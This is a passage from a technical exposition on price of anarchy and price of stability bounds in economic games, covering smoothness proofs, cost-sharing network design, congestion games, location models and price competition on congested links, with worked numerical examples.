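The method also works for payoffs. Write Πᵢ for provider i's payoff and W for social surplus, which may include benefits to customers as well as payoffs to providers. The smoothness inequality becomes

Σ Πᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s).

If the payoffs never add up to more than the surplus, then any equilibrium s satisfies W(s) ≥ Σ Πᵢ(s) ≥ Σ Πᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s). Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best surplus.

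In 2002 Adrian Vetta showed that this fraction is one half for a broad family of markets he called valid utility games. In these games, each provider chooses a set of sites to operate or customers to serve, and three conditions hold.

- **Diminishing returns.** The surplus depends only on the combined set of sites in operation. It never falls when someone adds a site, and a site adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. Mathematicians call such a function nondecreasing and submodular.
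- **Payoffs cover contributions.** Each provider earns at least its marginal contribution, which is the surplus with that provider minus the surplus if it closed and the others stayed as they are.
- **Payoffs fit within the surplus.** The providers together earn no more than the total surplus, and customers keep the rest.

Competition with a separate price for each customer satisfies the second condition. Suppose a customer values a service at 10, provider A can supply it at a cost of 3, and provider B at a cost of 5. A wins the customer at a price just under 5, since B cannot go lower without losing money, and earns 2. The surplus is 7 with A in the market and would be 5 without it, so A earns exactly what it contributes. If B did not exist, A would charge 10 and earn 7, again its full contribution.

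The proof starts from an equilibrium s and an optimum s*, and considers what provider i would earn by switching to its optimal sites.

1. By the second condition, it would earn at least the surplus that its optimal sites would add to the sites the other providers operate at the equilibrium.
2. By diminishing returns, those sites would add no less there than they would to a larger collection, made up of all the equilibrium sites together with the optimal sites of providers 1 to i − 1.
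3. Adding the larger collection's gains over all providers amounts to opening all the optimal sites, one provider after another, on top of the equilibrium. The gains add up to the surplus of both sets of sites together minus W(s).
4. Extra sites never reduce surplus, so both sets together are worth at least W(s*). The total gain is at least W(s*) − W(s).

The game is therefore smooth with λ = μ = 1, and W(s) ≥ W(s*)/2.

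A market with two customers and two providers reaches this limit. Customers x and y are each worth 1 to whoever serves them. Provider 1 can serve either customer, and provider 2 can serve x or stay out. If both serve x, competition drives the price to zero and neither earns anything, so each provider's payoff equals its marginal contribution.

If provider 1 serves x and provider 2 stays out, provider 1 earns 1 and would earn the same by moving to y. Provider 2 would still earn nothing by entering, so this is an equilibrium, with a surplus of 1. If provider 1 serves y and provider 2 serves x, each earns 1 and neither can do better, so this is also an equilibrium, with the best possible surplus of 2. The price of anarchy is 1/2 and the price of stability is 1.

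The bad equilibrium in this market looks fragile, because provider 2 would lose nothing by entering. If providers who serve the same customer split its value equally, provider 2 would enter to earn 1/2, provider 1 would move to y, and only the optimum would be stable. But splitting does not improve the guarantee. Suppose n providers all serve one customer worth 1, while n − 1 other customers worth 1/n each go unserved. Each provider earns 1/n and would earn the same by serving another customer, so none gains by moving. The surplus is 1, and the best possible is 2 − 1/n. With ten providers, the equilibrium achieves 53% of the optimum, and the fraction approaches one half as n grows.

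The first condition also matters, since it excludes most markets with building costs. Suppose the only customer is worth 1, provider A can open for free, and provider B must spend 0.9 to open. If both open, competition drives the price to zero. If only B is open, the surplus is 0.1 and A gains nothing by entering. This equilibrium achieves a tenth of the optimum, in which A serves the customer alone. The fourth step of the proof fails because opening both sites is worth only 0.1, less than the optimum's 1. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016) note in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* that without the requirement that surplus never falls, Vetta's theorem contains an additional term that depends on the surplus function.

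*The power of mediators* (2025) extends the guarantee of one half to providers with private information, such as their own costs, if each provider's information is statistically independent of the others'. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, applies it to producers who make content with the same AI tool and lose value when others make the same type. Each producer can change how often the tool gives each type of output, but not which type it gives most often.

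In Raghavan's example, two producers share the value of any type they both make, and the types are worth 3 and 2. At the symmetric equilibrium, each makes the better type with probability 4/5, and the expected surplus is 3.60. If both lowered that probability to 3/5, the surplus would be 3.80. A planner who could instruct them separately would have one always make the better type and the other toss a coin, for a surplus of 4.00. The equilibrium achieves 90% of this optimum. Competition makes the producers diversify, but less than a planner would want.

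### What the method needs

A smoothness proof needs, for each player, one alternative strategy whose result is easy to estimate whatever the others do. In the games above, the player's part of the optimum works. It does not work in games where players build a network by choosing links to one another, because if one player switches to its optimal links while the others keep their equilibrium links, the network may become disconnected. In many models a disconnected player has infinite cost, so no finite constants satisfy the smoothness inequality. Roughgarden notes that such games still have useful bounds, but their proofs choose each player's alternative based on the other players' equilibrium links.

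The method also requires the players' costs to add up to at least the social cost in every profile, as *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out. This condition fails whenever somebody outside the game bears part of the damage. If the players' costs always add up to more than the social cost, for example because the players pay tolls that the planner does not count as a loss, the bound is valid but can be higher than necessary.

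A third limitation is that a smoothness bound also covers mixed equilibria, so it cannot be lower than the worst of them. Suppose finitely many players each choose one link from a set of parallel links with affine delays. Pure equilibria then cost at most 4/3 of the optimum, but the coin-tossing equilibria described earlier reach 3/2 with two players and two links, and approach 2 with many of each. No smoothness proof can therefore give 4/3 for these games, and the known proofs use further properties of pure equilibria. For congestion games as a whole, however, Roughgarden proves that the best smoothness bound equals the worst case over pure equilibria, whatever set of delay functions is allowed.

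### Why prices usually require another proof

Price-setting games fail the first requirement because a provider often earns nothing at the optimal price. In the running example, the monopolist has no costs and faces demand of 1 − p at price p. The socially optimal price is 0, which gives a surplus of 1/2 and a profit of 0. At a price of 1, nobody buys and the surplus is 0. For these two prices, the smoothness inequality would require 0 ≥ λ/2 − μ × 0, which no positive λ satisfies. Yet the monopolist actually chooses a price of 1/2, which achieves three quarters of the maximum surplus.

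The location theorem does not apply either, because the monopolist's profit is 1/4 but the surplus it creates is 3/8. Customers who value the service at more than the price of 1/2 keep the difference. A provider that charges everyone the same price usually earns less than it contributes, unlike one that can set a separate price for each customer.

Part of the argument still works with a different alternative strategy. By charging 1/2, the monopolist can always earn 1/4, which is half of the best surplus, so any equilibrium must achieve at least half of the best surplus. This bound is weaker than the true figure of 3/4 because it leaves out the surplus that customers keep. With several providers, even a guaranteed profit is hard to find, because what a provider earns after changing its price depends on its rivals' prices and on how users then spread across congested services.

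Payments alone do not rule out a smoothness proof, as auctions show. According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), a smoothness proof for an auction gives each bidder an alternative bid and compares the bidders' payoffs plus the seller's revenue with the best surplus. Suppose one item goes to the highest bidder, who pays its own bid, and the highest value anyone places on the item is v. The bidder with that value could bid v/2 and would earn v/2 if it won. If it lost, another bidder must already be paying the seller at least v/2. Either way, the bidders' payoffs and the revenue add up to at least v/2 at an equilibrium, so the auction achieves at least half of the best surplus.

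For providers that set prices, the sharper proofs use the condition that each price maximizes its provider's profit. A provider raises its price until the gain on the customers it keeps balances the loss from those who leave. This ties each equilibrium price to the amount the provider sells and to how strongly users respond to price. For the monopolist, it fixes sales at half of the efficient level, which gives the ratio of 3/4. With several providers, the proof requires finding the worst market that satisfies every provider's condition at once.

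*Price Competition in Networked Markets* (2014) studies sellers who each price a link in a network and buyers who need a complete path. Its bound on efficiency loss depends on the number of monopolies, not on the total number of sellers. Earlier results had surplus falling exponentially as monopolies were added, but this paper finds many markets in which the loss grows only linearly. The proofs use the theory of minimum-cost flows, which describes the cheapest way to send goods through a network.

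## Bounding the best equilibrium

The bounds in the previous section cover every equilibrium, so they hold even if nobody coordinates the players. A regulator, standards body or mediator can sometimes achieve a better outcome by proposing one that each player is free to reject. *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (Li, 2008) describes a network coordinator who designs everyone's routes but cannot stop users from switching later, and so would propose the best Nash equilibrium.

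To bound the price of stability, it is enough to show that one good equilibrium exists. The standard proof starts from the social optimum and lets players make improving moves until none remain. A potential function limits how much the total cost can rise along the way.

### Firms that share the cost of links

Anshelevich and colleagues apply this method to n firms that each need a connection between two sites. Link e costs cₑ to build, and the firms that use it split the cost equally. Each firm chooses a path and pays its share of every link on it. The social cost C is the total cost of the links in use, which the firms' payments cover exactly. A justification for equal shares is that firms would pay the same amount on average if they arrived in random order and the first to reach a link paid for all of it. Each of x users would then pay cₑ with probability 1/x, or cₑ/x on average.

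Each extra user of a link lowers the others' payments, unlike on a congested road, where each extra user makes the others worse off. Firms therefore have a reason to use a link that others already use, even if a cheaper one is available. Suppose all n firms need to connect the same two cities and can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs n. If everyone uses the expensive link, each firm pays 1. A firm that moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium, and it costs n times the optimum. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

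The price of anarchy never exceeds n in these games. A firm that switched to its path in the optimum would pay at most the full cost of that path, which is at most the cost of the optimal network. At an equilibrium no firm can gain by switching, so each firm pays at most the cost of the optimal network, and the n firms together pay at most n times that cost.

### From the optimum to an equilibrium

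This is a congestion game, so it has the potential described earlier, with payments in place of delays. The first user of link e would pay cₑ, the next cₑ/2, and so on, so a link with x users contributes cₑH(x), where H(x) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x. For the whole network,

Φ(s) = Σ cₑH(xₑ).

For every link in use, H(xₑ) is at least 1 and at most H(n), so the potential lies between the true cost and H(n) times the true cost:

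C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ H(n) × C(s).

Now start from the optimum s* and let firms make improving moves in any order. As before, each move lowers Φ, and the moves end at an equilibrium s. Its cost satisfies

C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ H(n) × C(s*).

The price of stability is therefore at most H(n), which grows roughly as the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. H(n) is about 2.9 for ten firms, 5.2 for a hundred and 14.4 for a million. With a million firms, the worst equilibrium can cost a million times the optimum. The last step of the proof also gives a better bound for networks with little sharing. If no link in the optimum has more than ten users, the best equilibrium costs at most about 2.9 times the optimum, however many firms there are.

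Anshelevich and colleagues show that the bound still holds if a link's cost rises with the number of users, as long as each extra user adds no more than the one before. It also holds if links have limited capacity, or if each firm has a private cost for the path it chooses, such as one based on the path's length.

### A network that reaches H(n)

Suppose firms 1 to 4, each in a different town, need a connection from the same source. Firm i can build a private link for 1/i, or the firms can share a trunk line that costs 1.01, with free one-way links to the four towns. The optimum is for all four to share the trunk, but firm 4 would pay slightly less for its private link. Once it has left, firm 3 wants to leave, then firm 2, and finally firm 1.

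| Firms on the trunk | Each one's share | Cheapest private link among them | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.250 (firm 4) | 1.010 | 2.104 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 0.333 (firm 3) | 1.260 | 2.102 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.500 (firm 2) | 1.593 | 2.098 |
| 1 | 1.010 | 1.000 (firm 1) | 2.093 | 2.093 |
| 0 | – | – | 2.083 | 2.083 |

Each move saves a firm 0.01 or less, but the total cost doubles because each departing firm pays for a new link while the trunk costs as much as before. The final cost is H(4), or 25/12. With n firms it is H(n), and the ratio of the final cost to the optimal cost approaches H(n) as the price of the trunk approaches 1.

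No other equilibrium exists. Firm 4 would pay more than 1/4 on the trunk even if all the others joined it, so it never uses the trunk. Firm 3 can then share the trunk with at most two others, so it never uses it either, and the same reasoning applies to firms 2 and 1. A coordinator therefore cannot improve on what the firms do by themselves in this network.

Firm 4 saves only 0.0025 by leaving the trunk, so a switching cost of 0.003 would keep everyone on it. If the trunk cost 1.5, a switching cost that small would not remove the inefficiency, because firm 4 would cut its payment by a third by leaving. The equilibrium would still cost 1.39 times the optimum.

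Dividing the costs differently would not improve the worst case. Klimm and Schmand (2018), in *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally*, consider all rules that cover each link's cost exactly, depend only on that link's costs and users, and always leave at least one pure equilibrium. For costs with economies of scale, they prove that no such rule has a worst-case price of stability below H(n) or a worst-case price of anarchy below n, and equal sharing achieves both bounds.

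### Links that work in both directions

The four-firm example depends on one-way links. If traffic could also flow back along the free links, every firm could reach the source through firm 4's town and share a link that costs only 1/4. That network would be both optimal and an equilibrium. So for two-way links, H(n) is still an upper bound, but it may be far too high.

With two firms and a common source, Anshelevich and colleagues show that the price of stability is exactly 4/3, below the general bound of H(2) = 3/2. In their example, a direct link from the source to either firm costs 2, and a link between the firms costs slightly more than 1, say 1.01. The optimum uses one direct link and the link between the firms, for a total of 3.01. But the firm at the far end would pay 1.01 plus half of 2, or 2.01, so it builds its own direct link for 2, which raises the total to 4.

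Li proves that when n firms all connect to one destination, the price of stability grows at most in proportion to log n / log log n. To prove this, Li takes an equilibrium that the firms reach from the optimum by improving moves, and picks a number m so that about half of the equilibrium's cost lies on links with at least m users.

- If m is large, the potential is much higher than the cost, because a link with m users counts H(m) times in the potential. The potential cannot exceed H(n) times the optimal cost, so C(s) is at most 2H(n)/H(m) times the optimum.
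- If m is small, most of the cost lies on links that few firms share. Any firm could build a connection to a neighbor and then follow the neighbor's route. Since no firm gains by doing so, links with few users cannot be very expensive, and C(s) is at most 4m(m + 1) times the optimum.

The smaller of the two bounds always applies. It is largest when m is close to the square root of log n / log log n, which gives Li's result.

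| Two-way network | Best upper bound | Worst known example |
|---|---|---|
| One destination, with a firm at every other node | a constant | 1.818 |
| One destination | proportional to log n / log log n | 1.862 |
| Any pairs of sites | about H(n/2) | 2.245 |

The bound in the last row comes from *An H(n/2) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2014) and is only about 0.7 below H(n) for large n. The constant in the first row comes from *The price of stability for undirected broadcast network design* (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2020).

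According to Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, the potential method alone cannot give a constant bound, even if every node has a firm. Bilò and colleagues therefore choose the order of the improving moves. After a firm buys a new link outside the optimal network, nearby firms switch to routes through it, since each would pay at most half of its cost, and abandon any new links they bought earlier. New links of similar cost therefore end up far apart, and the optimal network has to be long enough to span the distances between them. This limits the total cost of the new links to a constant multiple of the optimum.

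Freeman and colleagues extend the constant bound to networks with one destination in which some nodes have no firm, as long as no link joins two such nodes. For other networks with one destination, Li's bound is still the best known, although some evidence suggests that the true figure is a constant. *Improved bounds on the price of stability in network cost sharing* shows that the price of stability is constant for a slightly looser notion of equilibrium that includes all Nash equilibria. The equilibria in the known bad examples are no worse than this looser notion allows, so the techniques behind those examples cannot produce a ratio that grows with n.

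### Congestion games

The potential method also works when users slow each other down. With finitely many players and affine delays ax + b, the price of anarchy is 5/2. A resource with x users contributes ax² + bx to the total delay and ax(x + 1)/2 + bx to the potential Φ. The total delay is therefore between Φ and 2Φ, so the equilibrium that the players reach from the optimum has at most twice the optimal delay.

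Using the equilibrium condition as well gives a sharper bound. Let s be the profile with the lowest potential, which is always an equilibrium. On each resource, let x be the number of users in s and y the number in the optimum s*. Two inequalities hold:

- Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*), because s has the lowest potential.
- C(s) ≤ Σ y(a(x + 1) + b), because no player gains by switching to its optimal strategy.

Multiply the first by √3 and add it to the second. For all whole numbers x and y,

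(1 − √3/2)x² + (√3/2)x − xy + (1 + √3/2)(y² − y) ≥ 0.

If y is 0, no term is negative. If y is 1, the left side equals (1 − √3/2)x(x − 1), which is never negative for any whole number x. If y is 2 or more, the left side is positive for every x. Applying this to each resource turns the combined inequality into √3 × C(s) ≤ (1 + √3) × C(s*), so the price of stability is at most 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues confirm in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) that this figure is exact for affine delays.

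The gap between the price of anarchy and the price of stability widens as delays become steeper. When delays are polynomials of degree d, the potential method bounds the price of stability by d + 1. At degree 4, the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 5 times the optimum, while in the worst it can be 267.6 times the optimum. If all players start from the same place and delays are affine, Anshelevich and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at most 4/3, the same figure as for a continuous flow of users.

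### Players of unequal size

The H(n) bound no longer holds if firms sharing a link pay in proportion to their traffic, which seems fairer than equal shares. Anshelevich and colleagues modify the trunk example so that the trunk costs 1, every private link costs 1/2, and each firm is twice as large as the one before, with sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on. The largest firm is bigger than all the others together, so it would pay more than 1/2 to use the trunk and switches to its private link. The next largest firm then does the same, and so on until every firm uses its private link. The only equilibrium costs n/2, while the optimum costs 1. With ten firms the ratio is 5, compared with at most 2.93 for firms of equal size.

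With three or more firms of unequal size, there may be no pure equilibrium. *Network Design with Weighted Players* (Chen and Roughgarden, 2007) therefore studies approximately stable outcomes. If the smallest firm has size 1, there is always an outcome that costs at most a constant multiple of log W times the optimum, where W is the firms' combined size. In that outcome, no firm can cut its payment by more than a factor proportional to the logarithm of the largest firm's size.

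Unequal player sizes matter even more for congestion. With linear delays, the price of stability is still at most 2. With polynomial delays of degree d, it is at most d + 1 when all players have the same size. For unequal sizes, Christodoulou and colleagues construct games whose price of stability grows at least as fast as (r/2)ᵈ⁺¹, where r is roughly d/ln d for large d. The price of anarchy in the same class is rᵈ⁺¹, so the best equilibrium can be almost as bad as the worst.

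A more powerful mediator would not help in these games. Suppose a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player its own part. If no player gains by ignoring the advice, this arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, and in some games it is better than any Nash equilibrium. In the games that Christodoulou and colleagues construct, however, each player can rule out all but one strategy by the kind of reasoning that applied to the four firms and the trunk, so random advice changes nothing. Inertia helps more, because the optimum itself is stable if players switch only when that would cut their cost by more than a factor of d + 1.

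### Shops that gain from locating together

Both ratios also apply to a recent model of shops choosing locations. In the classic model, which goes back to Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs, customers live evenly along a street of length 1 and go to the nearest shop. Each shop chooses its location to attract as many customers as possible, and shops at the same site split their customers equally. With two shops, the only equilibrium puts both at the midpoint. Customers then travel 1/4 on average, twice as far as they would if the shops were at the optimal locations, 1/4 and 3/4. With three shops, there is no pure equilibrium. When an equilibrium exists, the price of anarchy is at most 2.

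*Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (Anshelevich, Lin and Prisament, 2026) changes only how customers choose. A customer who travels distance D to a site with m shops bears a cost of D/m, so a site with two shops is as attractive as a site with one shop at half the distance. The social cost is the customers' total cost.

With n shops, this cost is at least 1/(4n). A site with m shops and a fraction u of the customers serves them at the lowest total cost, u²/(4m), when they live evenly on both sides of it. The sum over all sites is lowest, at 1/(4n), when each site's share of customers equals its share of shops.

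A single mall at the midpoint reaches this minimum, since the average distance is 1/4 and each customer's distance is divided by n. The mall is also an equilibrium. Suppose three shops are at the midpoint and one moves away. Its best new location is at 1/4 or 3/4. At 1/4 it attracts everyone from 0 to 1/3, the same share of customers it had before. The same calculation works for any number of shops, so the price of stability is 1. Two shops at the midpoint are optimal in this model, but in the classic one they give twice the minimum average distance.

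The worst equilibrium is harder to analyze because some customers pass one site to reach another. Suppose a street is 13 km long, with eight shops at kilometer 4 and two at kilometer 10. A customer at kilometer 12.5 has a cost of 2.5/2 = 1.25 at the nearer site and 8.5/8 = 1.06 at the farther one, and so travels past the nearer site. The proof that the price of anarchy is at most 225/64, or about 3.52, multiplies three factors:

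- A factor of 2 allows for sites that are at the edge of the area they serve instead of at its center.
- A factor of 9/8 allows for an uneven spread of customers. No shop can have more than twice as many customers as another, because the shop with fewer would move to the other's site.
- A factor of 25/16 allows for customers who travel past a site. At an equilibrium, each such group is at most a quarter as large as the number of customers at the site next to it.

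These worst cases probably cannot all occur together. The worst example in the paper has two shops at 7/32 and two at 25/32, slightly outside the ideal locations of 1/4 and 3/4, and its cost is only 65/64 of the optimum. The price of anarchy is therefore between about 1.02 and 3.52.

The result depends on how strongly customers value variety. If the cost were D/mᵖ with p below 1, an equilibrium might not exist, as in the classic model. The model also has no prices. If the shops in a mall sold identical goods and competed on price, their margins would fall towards zero, as in Bertrand competition, and a shop might prefer a site of its own.

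### Who proposes, and where the firms start

A good equilibrium is useful only if somebody has a reason to propose it. In the two-link network, the firms pay the whole social cost, so any of them would gain by persuading the others to use the cheap link. In the shop model, the number of customers is fixed, so the shops as a group do equally well in every equilibrium. A trade association would have no reason to prefer the efficient one, so a planning authority would have to propose it. Some regulators can change the game, for instance by letting the cheaper firm move first.

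Firms that can talk to each other may not need a proposer. An outcome is stable against groups if no group of firms can lower every member's payment by switching paths together. Such an outcome does not always exist in cost-sharing networks, but when it does, it costs at most H(n) times the optimum. Klimm and Schmand credit this bound to Roughgarden and Schrijvers.

The proof uses the potential again. If all n firms moved to the optimum together, at least one would not gain, and we label it firm n. If the others moved without it, at least one of them would not gain, and we label that one firm n − 1. We label the remaining firms in the same way. Firm i then pays no more in s than it would pay in the optimal network if only firms 1 to i shared the links. Adding up these upper limits, as if the firms arrived one after another, gives exactly Φ(s*), which is at most H(n) × C(s*).

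Requiring stability against groups rules out the bad equilibrium in the two-link network when n is at least 2, because all the firms would move to the cheap link together. But it does not rule out the private links in the four-firm example, because firm 4 would refuse to return to the trunk. The other firms would have to pay firm 4 to come back, under an enforceable agreement.

The chain of inequalities holds from any initial outcome, so improving moves always end at an equilibrium that costs at most H(n) times as much as that outcome. A coordinator who can find only a network that costs 1.4 times the minimum can start the firms there and guarantee an equilibrium that costs at most 1.4 × H(n) times the minimum. But if all the firms in the two-link network start on the expensive link, none of them moves, and the cost stays at n times the minimum.

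Reaching the equilibrium can also take a long time. Anshelevich and colleagues construct a network in which the firms' best responses, made one at a time in a particular order, follow the pattern of a binary counter. The number of moves before the firms reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of firms.

Many networks start empty, with no coordinator or initial plan. In one model that Freeman and colleagues describe, firms arrive one by one, each choosing its cheapest path, and switch to cheaper paths only after everyone has arrived. With two-way links, the final cost is at most a power of log n times the optimum, whereas the worst equilibrium can cost n times the optimum. On ring-shaped networks, if firms arrive one by one and never move again, the total cost is at most twice the optimum, according to *Improved bounds on equilibria solutions in the network design game* (2018).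 Firms in a growing market would more plausibly keep switching paths while others are still arriving, and Freeman and colleagues list the efficiency loss in that case as an open question.

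## Providers that set prices on congested links

In the routing games of the earlier sections, nobody owned the links, and the loss came from the delay users caused one another. When a road or a data link has an owner who charges for it, the price changes which link users choose. A well-chosen price can remove the loss, as the fee on Pigou's variable route did, but rival owners have no reason to choose that price, and their competition can create a new loss.

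### The model

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar study parallel links from one origin to one destination. The users are each very small, total one unit of traffic, and all have to cross. Link i has a delay lᵢ(x) when x units of traffic use it. The delay is zero on an empty link, never falls as traffic rises, and is convex, meaning that each extra user adds at least as much delay as the one before.

The providers set their prices at the same time, and users then settle into a Wardrop equilibrium. All users have the same reservation value R for the sum of price and delay. The solution concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium. Social surplus is the sum of (R − lᵢ(xᵢ))xᵢ over the links. Some markets with very convex delays have no pure price equilibrium, and the bounds below cover only markets that have one.

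### One example under three kinds of ownership

Suppose link 1 has a delay of x²/3 and link 2 a delay of 2x/3, where x is the share of users on that link. To minimize total delay, a planner would send 2/3 of the users over link 1, since one more user would then add 4/9 to the total delay on either link. If both links are free, users spread out until the delays are equal, with √3 − 1, or about 73%, on link 1. The table also shows the outcomes with one owner and with two, for a reservation value of 1.

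| Prices set by | Share on link 1 | Total delay | Fraction of best surplus | Price plus delay for each user | Kept by users | Kept by providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (free use) | 73% | 0.179 | 99.3% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| One owner of both links | 67% | 0.173 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Two rival owners | 58% | 0.183 | 98.8% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

The monopolist's prices divide traffic exactly as the planner would. The two rivals' prices shift traffic too far, so the division errs in the opposite direction from free use, and total delay is slightly higher than if nobody charged.

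### Why a monopolist divides the traffic correctly

If users of the monopolist's links paid less than R in price and delay combined, the monopolist could raise all its prices by the same small amount without anyone switching links or leaving, and its revenue would rise. At the revenue-maximizing prices, every link in use therefore has a price of exactly R − lᵢ(xᵢ), and revenue is the sum of (R − lᵢ(xᵢ))xᵢ. This sum is also the social surplus, so the monopolist chooses the same division of traffic as the planner and keeps the whole surplus.

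In the example it charges 0.85 on link 1 and 0.78 on link 2. Each price is 5/9 plus the delay that a user imposes on others, which is xᵢ times the slope of the delay function. Only the difference between the two prices affects which link users choose, so adding 5/9 to both doesn't reduce efficiency.

### What a rival adds to the price

With two owners, provider 1 takes p₂ as given. Users spread out until both links cost them the same, so provider 1 can attract x₁ users only at the price

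p₁ = p₂ + l₂(1 − x₁) − l₁(x₁).

If it takes on slightly more traffic, its price must fall for two reasons: its own link gets slower, and the rival's link gets faster. The price falls at the rate l₁′ + l₂′, the sum of the slopes of the two delay functions at the current traffic. Revenue p₁x₁ is at its peak when the gain from an extra user, p₁, equals the loss on existing users, x₁(l₁′ + l₂′). The same reasoning applies to provider 2, so as long as users pay less than R in total,

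pᵢ = xᵢ(l₁′ + l₂′).

The xᵢlᵢ′ part of the price is the efficient fee, and the rest is a markup that exists only because a different provider owns the other link. When provider 1 raises its price, some of its users move to link 2 and slow it down, which makes link 2 a worse alternative for the users who stay. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar describe those users as more locked in. A monopolist gains nothing from slowing link 2, because it owns that link too.

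In the example, the efficient fees at the duopoly's traffic would be 0.22 on link 1 and 0.28 on link 2, so link 1 should be cheaper. The duopolists add markups of 0.39 and 0.16, which raise the prices to 0.61 and 0.44, and link 1 loses users it should serve. Equal markups would not affect which link users choose. This happens with identical links, where the two rivals split the traffic evenly and no efficiency is lost. If the markups differ, a duopoly on two links is less efficient than a monopoly, as long as users pay less than R in total.

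### The bound of 5/6

In the worst case, users have a reservation value of 1, link 1 has no delay, and link 2 has a delay of 3x/2 when it carries a share x of the users. The optimum sends everyone over link 1, for a surplus of 1. In the duopoly, each provider's price is its share of users times the sum of the two delay slopes, so the prices are 3x₁/2 and 3x₂/2. Users are indifferent between the links when 3x₁/2 = 3x₂/2 + 3x₂/2, where the last term is the delay on link 2, so x₁ = 2x₂. Link 1 gets 2/3 of the users at a price of 1, and link 2 gets 1/3 at a price of 1/2. Each user on link 2 also bears a delay of 1/2, which reduces the surplus by 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, to 5/6.

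Neither provider can earn more by changing its price alone. When provider 2 charges 1/2, provider 1 earns x₁(2 − 3x₁/2), which is largest at x₁ = 2/3. When provider 1 charges 1, provider 2 earns x₂(1 − 3x₂/2), which is largest at x₂ = 1/3.

Changing the slope of link 2's delay shows why 3/2 is the worst value.

| Delay on link 2 | Share on link 2 | Delay suffered there | Fraction of best surplus | Price plus delay for each user |
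|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 33% | 0.17 | 94.4% | 0.33 |
| x | 33% | 0.33 | 88.9% | 0.67 |
| 3x/2 | 33% | 0.50 | 83.3% | 1.00 |
| 3x | 17% | 0.50 | 91.7% | 1.00 |
| 6x | 8% | 0.50 | 95.8% | 1.00 |

Until the delay on link 2 reaches 3x/2, making it steeper lengthens the wait for the third of users who are on that link when they should be on link 1. Beyond that point, provider 1 already charges the full reservation value and cannot raise its price, so a steeper delay only drives users off link 2.

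Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that every pure equilibrium in their model achieves at least 5/6 of the maximum surplus, for any number of links and any assignment of links to owners. They assume that a provider whose link carries traffic without delay owns no other link, and that at least one provider has smooth delay functions.

The proof is difficult because the worst case ranges over every convex delay function. However, only the value and slope of each function at the equilibrium traffic and at the optimal traffic matter. The proof replaces the functions with these numbers and minimizes the surplus ratio subject to the inequalities the numbers must satisfy. The conditions for a minimum imply that in the worst case the optimum has no delay on any link. Some link, say link 1, carries less traffic at the equilibrium than at the optimum, so it has no delay at the equilibrium either.

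For two links, set R = 1 and suppose that each user's price and delay add up to 1. If they added up to less, lowering R to that sum would preserve the equilibrium and make the same delay a larger share of the surplus. Let l be the delay on link 2 at the equilibrium and s the slope of that link's delay function there.

- Link 1 has no delay, so its price is 1. Provider 1 would gain by cutting it unless x₁s ≥ 1.
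- The price of link 2 is 1 − l. Provider 2 would gain by raising it unless x₂s ≤ 1 − l.
- Together these give x₂/x₁ ≤ 1 − l, and hence x₂ ≤ (1 − l)/(2 − l). The lost surplus is x₂l, which is at most l(1 − l)/(2 − l).
- A convex delay that starts from zero is at most its slope times the traffic, so l ≤ x₂s ≤ 1 − l, and l is at most 1/2.

Between 0 and 1/2, the limit on the lost surplus rises with l, and at 1/2 it equals 1/6.

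Only the last of these conditions requires an empty link to have no delay. Without it, l can go up to 2 − √2, or about 0.59, where the limit on the loss peaks at 3 − 2√2. The guarantee then drops from 0.833 to 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828. A pair of links, one with no delay and the other with a delay of √2x + 0.17, has an efficiency within rounding of this figure. Delays that do not depend on traffic therefore lower the guarantee only slightly when the links run side by side.

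The bound does not depend on the number of providers. Suppose ten links, each with its own owner and a delay of 15x, replace the congested link in the worst case. Each carries 1/30 of the users, the good link still carries 2/3, and the surplus is still 5/6. An entrant whose link also had no delay would start a Bertrand price war with the good link's owner and restore full efficiency. More generally, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar note that the ratio tends to 1 as the whole market, users included, is copied many times.

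### Links in series

A journey often needs several links in a row, each with its own owner. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar give an example with two paths in *Costs of Competition in General Networks*. Path 1 consists of n links without delay, each owned by a different provider, and path 2 is a single link with a delay of x/2 when it carries traffic x. The reservation value is 1. Each owner on path 1 charges x₁/2, where x₁ is the traffic on that path, so its users pay nx₁/2 in total.

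| Owners on path 1 | Share on path 2 | Price plus delay for each user | Fraction of best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 83% | 0.83 | 65.3% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.98 | 51.9% |

An owner that raises its price also drives users away from the other links on its path, but it ignores the revenue their owners lose. Path 1 becomes so expensive that nearly everyone takes the congested path. The fraction approaches 1/2 as n grows, and Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that it cannot fall below 1/2 when empty links have no delay. The bound holds only for equilibria in which the path carries traffic. If two owners on the same path each charge the full reservation value, neither can bring users back by cutting its own price, so even a path with no delay can go unused.

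When links are in series, a delay that is present even on an empty link can greatly reduce efficiency. If path 2 has a delay of 0.8 + 0.08x and path 1 has 100 owners, 88% of users still take path 2, and the market achieves 23% of the best surplus. Other values can bring this share of the surplus arbitrarily close to zero.

### General networks

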